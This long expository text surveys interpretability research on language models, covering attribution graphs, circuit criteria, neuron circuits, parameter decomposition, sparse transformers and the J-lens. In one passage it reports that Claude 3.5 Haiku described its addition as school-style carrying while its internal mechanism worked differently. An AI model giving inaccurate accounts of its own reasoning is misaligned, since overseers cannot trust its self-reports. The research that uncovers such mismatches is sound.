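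Researchers studying a model trained to play the board game Othello first assumed that it would represent each square as holding a black or a white piece. It actually represented whether the piece belonged to the current player or the opponent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses this example to argue for discovering features with a dictionary, which would not have built in the wrong assumption. But when Robert Aizi trained SAEs on an Othello model in 2024, he found only 9 of the 180 board-state features he was looking for. He could tell that the other 171 were missing only because he already knew what an Othello board can contain.

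## Tracing circuits through a replacement model

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Researchers developed transcoders to show this. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the layer's neurons. Each feature has incoming weights, which determine when it is active, and an outgoing vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

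The dot product of one feature's outgoing vector and a later feature's incoming weights gives the strength of the direct connection between them. SAE features in successive layers have no such number, because an MLP's nonlinear neurons lie between them.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used these connections to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one predicted token. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to a wide range of Haiku's behaviour.

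### Building an attribution graph

The method has six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.
2. Substitute the transcoder for all the MLP layers. This gives the replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads.
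3. Run the original model on one prompt and hold its attention proportions and rescaling factors constant. Then add an error term at each layer, equal to whatever the transcoder gets wrong there.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on every later feature and on the output scores.
5. Prune the parts that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

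The effect of a source s on a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

effect = a_s × w_st

The effects add up to the target's total input. Here is an invented example for a feature that makes "Austin" more likely:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Error terms | | | 0.4 |

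The total is 4.2. We can read this table much like the house equation, but only for one prompt. Suppose the "Texas" feature is active at the token "Dallas" and an attention head carries its effect to the end of the sentence. If the head gives "Dallas" 0.8 of its attention in this prompt and 0.2 in another, the part of the weight that passes through the head is a quarter as large in the other prompt. Each feature also has a threshold. If the threshold for "say Austin" is 3, removing "Texas" lowers the total to 2.2 and switches "say Austin" off.

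Golden's equation for a single prompt relied on the same kind of freezing, but its terms were whole tokens with millions of coefficients between them. The terms of an attribution graph are features, which people can often label. With the error terms included, the graph also reproduces the original model's scores exactly, but the error terms make up any difference, so the match isn't evidence that the graph is right.

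Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To choose which to keep, the pruning program converts the absolute values of the effects on each target into shares that sum to 100%. In the table, "Texas" has a 48% share of the effects on "say Austin", and "Dallas" has 14%. If "Dallas" also supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", its total influence on "say Austin" is 14% + 60% × 48%, or about 43%. The program adds up influence this way along paths of every length.

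Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers group similar features by hand. For example, a smaller model related to Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers group them together.

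### Agreement with the original model

Without error terms, the replacement model matches the original much less closely. For the 18-layer model, its most likely next token was the same as the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error (21.7%, against 11.5% for the 18-layer model). Barez and colleagues add that agreement on the top token doesn't show how well the other probabilities match, and that there is little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of text.

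The replacement model and the original can also reach the same answer by different mechanisms. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model relies on that reinforcement, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works.

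To measure such differences, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version with frozen attention and error terms. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did predict which features matter to which others. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of ablating it was 0.72.

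Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe in detail come from that quarter, and they say even these explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state and then its capital. The attribution graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. The "Texas" features combine with "say a capital" features, which the word "capital" activates, to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route works alongside a shortcut.

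Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting groups of features. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a successful swap in Alpaca, because nobody had trained Haiku's transcoder to find a variable for the state, whereas in Alpaca a training program had searched for the directions that made the swaps work.

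The tests are lenient in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues often needed to push features well outside their normal range. They also held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that effects on features before that layer match the graph's predictions. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which the set-up doesn't guarantee.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

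The graph for "36+59=" has separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" means from 87 to 97, only 95 satisfies both conditions.

The features that combine the two inputs work like entries in an addition table, and there is a mathematical reason why the model needs them. Before its threshold, a feature's total is the sum of a contribution from each input and a constant. If f(a, b) is the total for a + b, then:

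f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

With a threshold of zero, a feature that detects a sum of 5 would need its total input to be above zero for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for those two sums add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter would also be above zero, and the feature would respond to it too. The model therefore can't detect the sum in one step and needs an intermediate step.

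Ameisen and colleagues checked the two paths by inhibiting features on each. When they inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. When they inhibited the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92. The results therefore show the separation between the paths more clearly than the exact effect of each change.

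When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the answer "95" in that conversation contained the same features as before. Disrupting the last-digit path left the approximate path mostly intact, but it should have disturbed the calculation of the tens if Haiku had carried a 1. A carrying step could still be hidden in the error terms, although the experiments gave no evidence of one.

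Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its ability to add develops separately as training adjusts the weights.

The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic problems. It is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. Each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number, so the model can find the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Using the same feature for arithmetic problems and citations is the kind of shared mechanism that Davies's condition for tacit rules requires.

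### Criteria for a circuit

Researchers who look for the circuit behind a whole task, rather than one answer, need to decide when they have found it. The usual criteria are faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Arora and colleagues define the first two with a score m, such as the difference between the model's scores for "is" and "are":

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

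completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m_model is the intact model's score, and m_none is the score after ablating all the parts under study. m_circuit is the score after ablating everything outside the circuit, and m_rest is the score after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Lower completeness is better because it measures how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

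Suppose the intact model scores 6, the fully ablated model scores 0, and either of two heads can produce the full score alone. A circuit with just one of these heads has the ideal faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, instead of the ideal 0, because the other head still produces the full score after we ablate the first. A circuit with both heads has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

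Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. In this example, removing either head from the two-head circuit leaves its faithfulness at 1, so testing each head separately would make both seem unnecessary. A better test is to remove one head first and then check whether removing the other changes faithfulness. Otherwise, researchers could discard the kind of backup that McGrath and colleagues found in DeepMind's model.

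The ablation method matters here too. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues, who found that apparently minor details of the method strongly affect measures of faithfulness.

### Attention, inactive features and errors

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head attends to one word and not another. For some prompts, this is the main question. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed the previous "Aunt".

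The same gap makes the graph for a multiple-choice question nearly useless. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that is active after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three "correct answer" features, but could only guess at how these features direct attention.

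Since attention depends on both a query and a key, an explanation would have to cover pairs of features, one from each side. With 235 active features at each of two positions, there are about 55,000 possible pairs for a single head. Several heads may also contribute to the same result. Barez and colleagues mention later research, including a study by Kamath and colleagues, indicating that even simple copying of this kind involves many interacting features. They still list extending cross-layer transcoders to attention as an open problem.

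Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the graph therefore leaves out the "can't answer" features, even though their suppression is the important event. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They had to suspect that the comparison would matter, but the graphs are supposed to reveal mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

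Error terms affect the original model's later computation, but the graph can't show where they came from or what they mean. In one example graph, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the most influential nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a path ends when it reaches an error term. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could see that Haiku's refusal features were active, but not what had activated them. Such a request is unlike most of the transcoder's training data, and is the kind of input that safety researchers would most like to understand.

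### From single prompts to a general rule

Ameisen and colleagues describe the goal of circuit research as a set of interpretable units with connections that hold for every input. They say that their graphs fall short of this goal because each is valid for one prompt. Even if we had a perfect graph for each of a million prompts, we would still need to find out what the graphs have in common.

Some of the transcoder's connections don't depend on the prompt. These are the products of outgoing vectors and incoming weights described earlier, without the part that passes through attention. But millions of features share the same residual stream, so nearly all of them are connected to some degree. Many strong connections, which the researchers call interference weights, have no effect in practice because they link features that are never active together.

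To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection V by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together:

V × E[a_s × a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over a large sample of text. If a connection has a strength of 5 but its features are never active together, the result is 0. The formula removes much of the interference, but also some real rules. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a value of 0. The formula would therefore erase the kind of rule that keeps "can't answer" features off for familiar names.

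The approach worked best on addition. When the researchers kept only connections between features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers that end in 5. The result resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found, but it also shows how the heuristics connect.

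Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers can test a feature on every problem. Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features when they relied only on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they thought a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" detected any sum ending in 5. There is no complete list of requests that a model ought to refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be harder to find.

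Feature splitting affects transcoders too, and can leave features too narrow to represent a general rule. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature. No such feature was active on all twelve, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A rule that people would express once may therefore appear in the graphs as many features for different contexts.

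### Circuits made of neurons

The nodes of a graph can be transcoder features, the model's own neurons or, in other methods, components of its weights. Arora and colleagues tested neurons as nodes on Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that require subject-verb agreement. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", not "do".

A circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is roughly as small as a circuit of SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output instead of the activations of its hidden units. Switching to hidden units made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed most of the remaining gap. It freezes the non-linear parts of the model, much as Golden did.

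Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands per token that inneratom-ai reported, but the tasks are very different. Arora and colleagues measured only the choice between two forms of a verb. They also mean-ablated the other neurons, which can preserve whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. The 200 neurons therefore explain how the model chooses between "do" and "does", but not how it arrives at those two candidates.

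Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained for conversation. Their program selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

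It is encouraging that different models and different kinds of parts lead to such similar accounts. However, the researchers knew which groups to look for, and the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of the circuit. The descriptions don't cover what most of the other 234 neurons contribute.

Neurons are part of the original model, so a graph made from them needs no error terms to cover a transcoder's mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons worse than transcoder features on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison kept only neurons above a chosen activation level, instead of simply replacing the transcoder features with neurons. It is therefore still unsettled whether neurons or transcoder features give better graphs.

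### Automation and cost

Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They report that a follow-up system, ADAG, largely addresses this by automating the process, including grouping and describing neurons. Automatic descriptions would save much labour, but someone still has to check them against the model.

Other researchers can now trace circuits without building the software themselves. Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It computes attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users change features to test the results. According to Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have collaborated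 on replications and extensions.

Training the transcoders is the expensive part. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The cost rises quickly with depth because features in each layer need a separate outgoing vector for every later layer. Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

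(e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

where d is the model's width, L is its number of layers, and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. With e at 32, a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-3 would have about 38 million features and 23 trillion weights, roughly 130 times as many weights as GPT-3 itself.

Barez and colleagues found few applications of cross-layer transcoders so far, and little evidence about how accurate they would be for models with 70 billion parameters. Neuron circuits don't require training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues consider their neuron-based method practical for large models, but their main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters.

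## Decomposing the weights

A language model's weights stay the same from one text to the next, so any rule that the model carries over to a new text must be in them. Transcoders only imitate the model on a sample of texts, so they may fail on other kinds of text, and they don't show which of the model's own weights we would have to change to alter a rule.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up the weights themselves in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method they developed mainly at Goodfire.

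### Many ways to split a matrix

A transformer stores its weights in matrices, which are tables that turn one list of numbers into another. The simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one piece. It reads a single number from the input x, by multiplying x by a list V, and writes that number along a fixed direction U:

output = U × (V · x)

A matrix that doubles both of its inputs, x1 and x2, turns (3, 3) into (6, 6) and can be split in more than one way. One split has a piece that doubles x1 and a piece that doubles x2. Another has a piece that adds x1 + x2 to both outputs and a piece that adds x1 − x2 to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both pairs of pieces add up to the same matrix.

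To choose between these pairs, we need to know what inputs the matrix receives. Suppose the two numbers in each input are always either equal, like (3, 3), or opposite, like (4, −4). For (3, 3) the difference is zero, so only the sum piece is needed. For (4, −4) the sum is zero, so only the difference piece is needed. The pieces that double one number at a time are both needed for every one of these inputs. Parameter decomposition therefore favors the sum and difference pieces, because each input needs only one of them.

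Dan Braun and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each of its components was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components for GPT-3 would contain 175 trillion numbers. Later that year, stochastic parameter decomposition replaced these components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. A piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, while the full matrix has 589,824. Researchers tested both methods mostly on toy models, though one group applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small.

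### How VPD works

VPD keeps the rank-one pieces and adds a harder test of which ones an input needs. Training repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder Δ, so that W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Use a separate network to predict, from the model's activations, how important each piece is at each token. The importance g runs from 0 to 1, and the remainder always gets 0.
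3. Multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1, called a mask. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear.
4. Run the model with the masked weights and compare its next-token probabilities with the original model's.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to lower the loss.

The language model's own weights never change. The loss has five terms:

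| Term | What it penalises | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks a search can find | Unimportant pieces are removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | The total of g^p over all pieces | Each token needs few pieces |
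| Frequency minimality | g^p × log₂(1 + the piece's total g^p over the batch) | Each piece does one simple job |
| Remainder size | The squared size of Δ | The pieces add up to the original weights |

Here p is a positive number that the researchers choose, and a batch is the set of texts in one training step.

The frequency term is meant to keep a single piece from doing two unrelated jobs. Suppose each job comes up on 100 tokens in a batch and the piece doing it has an importance of 1 each time. The importance minimality penalty is 200 whether one piece does both jobs or two pieces do one each. The frequency term adds 200 × log₂(201), or about 1,530, for the single piece and 200 × log₂(101), or about 1,332, for the two specialised pieces, so it favours splitting the jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and they still found some pieces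 with two unrelated jobs.

### Pieces that cancel

Suppose one piece adds 5 points to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher who removed all the seemingly unnecessary pieces at once would conclude that the model uses neither. Removing only the piece that subtracts raises the score by 5, which makes the token about 148 times as likely relative to the others.

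VPD would penalise giving both pieces an importance of 0, because the masks could then keep one and drop the other. It would also penalise marking only one as important, because the masks could still drop the other. The loss is low only if both have an importance of 1, which is correct because both affect the computation.

Random masks can miss this problem when it consists of many small effects. Suppose there are 100 pairs of pieces, and in each pair one piece adds 0.1 to a score and the other subtracts 0.1. Random masks typically shift the score by about 0.4, because the errors mostly cancel. The largest shift, 10, comes from keeping every piece that adds and removing every piece that subtracts. VPD searches for damaging combinations like this one by adjusting the masks step by step with calculus, whereas its predecessor used only random masks.

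The strict test also makes it possible to combine explanations of different texts. If one set of pieces is enough for one text and another set for a second, the two sets together should work for both, because adding back unimportant pieces makes no difference. Without the strict test, a decomposition could consist of a separate piece for each training text, each producing the right output in a way that has nothing to do with how the model works. Such a decomposition would be a lookup table and would fail on new texts.

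### Results on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a general collection of text. They then used VPD to decompose all of it except the vocabulary tables, which hold more than half of the parameters. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average token needed 205.

With all the pieces but not the remainder, the model's average prediction penalty was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces, it rose to 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a fifth. The original model had that penalty about 12% of the way through its training. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was about 10% when OpenAI's dictionary replaced just one layer, but the figures are hard to compare because the developers may not have trained the two models equally efficiently.

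The pieces don't fully pass VPD's own test, because masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces severely damages the model. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage from adversarial masks with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Setting all the decomposed weights to zero gives 67.

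The researchers argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts of the model that are otherwise inactive. They don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single texts to combine into a general account. This is a serious gap, since VPD's main advantage over building a separate graph for each prompt is that its explanations can be combined.

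They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the parts. But they had trained VPD to match the model's final output and the transcoders to match each layer. When they trained both methods on the same objectives, VPD lost this advantage, although it held up better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained on.

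To measure how interpretable the pieces are, the researchers showed a language model several examples that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

The clearest difference from transcoders was in feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. (This figure is below 10,000 because they counted pieces in use differently here.) Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they were given. A list of parts is more credible if its length doesn't depend on how many parts the researchers allow, although a stable length doesn't prove that the parts are the right ones.

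### Attention across several heads

Unlike attribution graphs, VPD can help explain attention patterns, because it decomposes the query and key matrices in the same way as the rest. A head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. Each pair contributes

(what the query piece reads) × (how well the two pieces match in that head) × (what the key piece reads)

The match also depends on the distance between the two tokens. In the model's second layer, VPD used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so each score is a sum of only 720 terms plus the small remainder.

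One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key piece responds to "it". If the query piece has a value of 4 at "is", the key piece has a value of 3 at "it", and the match between them is 0.5, the pair adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the attention score in "it is". In "she is", the key piece's value is about 0, so the pair adds almost nothing. Consistent with this, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the query piece is usually important only after words like "it" or "there", even though it responds to "is" in both phrases.

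Other pairs work in several heads at once. Researchers had long described "previous token heads", which attend mainly to the previous token. The second layer of this model has one, but other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. A single pair of pieces, active on nearly every token, accounts for the attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's six heads. Removing the pair's query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads that normally showed it. Someone studying each head separately would have found several partial copies of one mechanism.

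### Brackets and emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits made of these pieces. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. When they removed everything outside the circuit at once, they could reduce the circuit for this prediction to 14 pieces, but this small circuit failed completely under adversarial masks. A circuit they selected with adversarial masks had 162 pieces, even though it was for the shorter text "<u".

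Researchers removed the pieces of the larger circuit for "<u,v" through which the second layer's attention writes to the residual stream. The probability of ">" stayed close to 1 when everything outside the circuit was switched off, but fell to 0.015 when they removed the same pieces from the original model. Small circuits that researchers find by a single, fixed ablation may therefore leave out most of the computation. The larger circuits are also incomplete, because they show how strongly the pieces influence each other but not the function that connects them, so we can't use them to calculate the model's output.

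Editing the weights tests whether researchers understand a piece well enough to predict the effect of changing it. Several pieces in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. The researchers replaced the write direction of one of these pieces with the direction that raises the score of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

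They compared this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA with 947 training examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, near emoticons and in other text. With 10 examples, LoRA did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers say they picked the task because it had such specialised pieces, so the edit shows that this kind of change is possible but doesn't show that it usually works.

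### Larger models

GPT-3 is about 2,600 times the size of the model in this study, and Kimi K3 is about 42,000 times its size. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried parameter decomposition on larger models, though for most of their tests they decomposed only one weight matrix per model. They compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), using the intruder test, where chance is 0.20:

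| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

ASPD splits a weight matrix into pieces and trains them together with a sparse dictionary of activation features, each of which switches one piece on or off. The pieces are trained to reproduce the output of that matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers. Cao and colleagues suggest this is why ASPD works better on deep models.

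VPD's poor scores come from the developers of a rival method, who applied it to single matrices instead of whole models. VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models even when they ignored low importances, as Bushnaq's team had. These results are a reason to doubt that VPD scales in its present form, but no one has yet used it to decompose a whole model of this size.

ASPD also lacks much of what made VPD attractive. Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the pieces add up to the original matrix and that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects in their tests. ASPD's training therefore doesn't rule out feature splitting, and researchers set the number of pieces by choosing the dictionary size.

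The pieces are still useful for edits. When Cao and colleagues removed the pieces of Qwen-3-8B that most affected a chosen feature, the change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random pieces. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9. They also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and found some that match a known circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence. Several similar pieces remained only partly understood.

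### Training sparse networks

The other option is to train a network that is easier to take apart, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, from all of the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

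The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they mean-ablated everything else. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same prediction penalty. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

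One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons, one attention head and nine connections:

1. A "quote detector" neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark.
2. A "quote type" neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, the head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type from it.
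4. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

We can read this circuit almost like the house equation. But its parts have 41 connections in total, and the 32 that this circuit doesn't use may matter in other texts. Some of the parts also respond to things outside this task.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2 and passes, while a flat list with one has an average of 0.1 and doesn't. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, which should lead the model to close it with one bracket instead of two.

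Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. These results are unusually good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict errors on inputs unlike the ones they had studied. Tests on short lists alone would have suggested that the model counts correctly.

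Even single weights may be interpretable in these models. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

### The cost of sparsity and links to dense models

Training and running sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as it does for dense models of similar ability. Setting more parameters to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

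They say sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones, and hope instead to reach the level of GPT-3. They studied three circuits by hand, for tasks they had chosen because they seemed simple, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

To learn about existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one. Before each attention and MLP layer, small networks called bridges translate the activations of one model into those of the other. The combined system is trained to match the dense model's predictions even when it switches from one model to the other partway through.

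The researchers then changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal from double to single and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways a bridge can translate, but the dense model may still compute it through different connections.

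Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on texts that involve one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take much less compute, but researchers would have to decide in advance which texts involve the behaviour, and the circuits they found might not apply to texts they had left out.

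## Putting internal states and learned rules into words

Even a perfect decomposition of the weights would leave researchers with thousands of pieces to describe. Language models are good at writing descriptions, so researchers have tried translating activations into words and asking models what rules they have learned. But a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything, including a computation that never took place.

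### Reading activations through the vocabulary

The simplest translation method is the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its final vector into scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same output weights to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. This works well in a model's last layers, but earlier layers may use different directions for the same concepts.

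Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation would change the final vector at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

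scores = W × norm(J × h)

where W is the model's output weights and norm is its usual rescaling step. Without J, this is the logit lens.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the output weights use the first as the score for "the" and the second as the score for "spider". A middle layer stores the numbers in the opposite order, and later layers swap them back. If the middle activation is (3, 1), the logit lens scores "the" at 3 and "spider" at 1 (ignoring the rescaling). J includes the later swap, so it turns the activation into (1, 3), and the J-lens correctly ranks "spider" first.

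The tuned lens, an older method, trains a table for each layer to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps in between.

The researchers tested the J-lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

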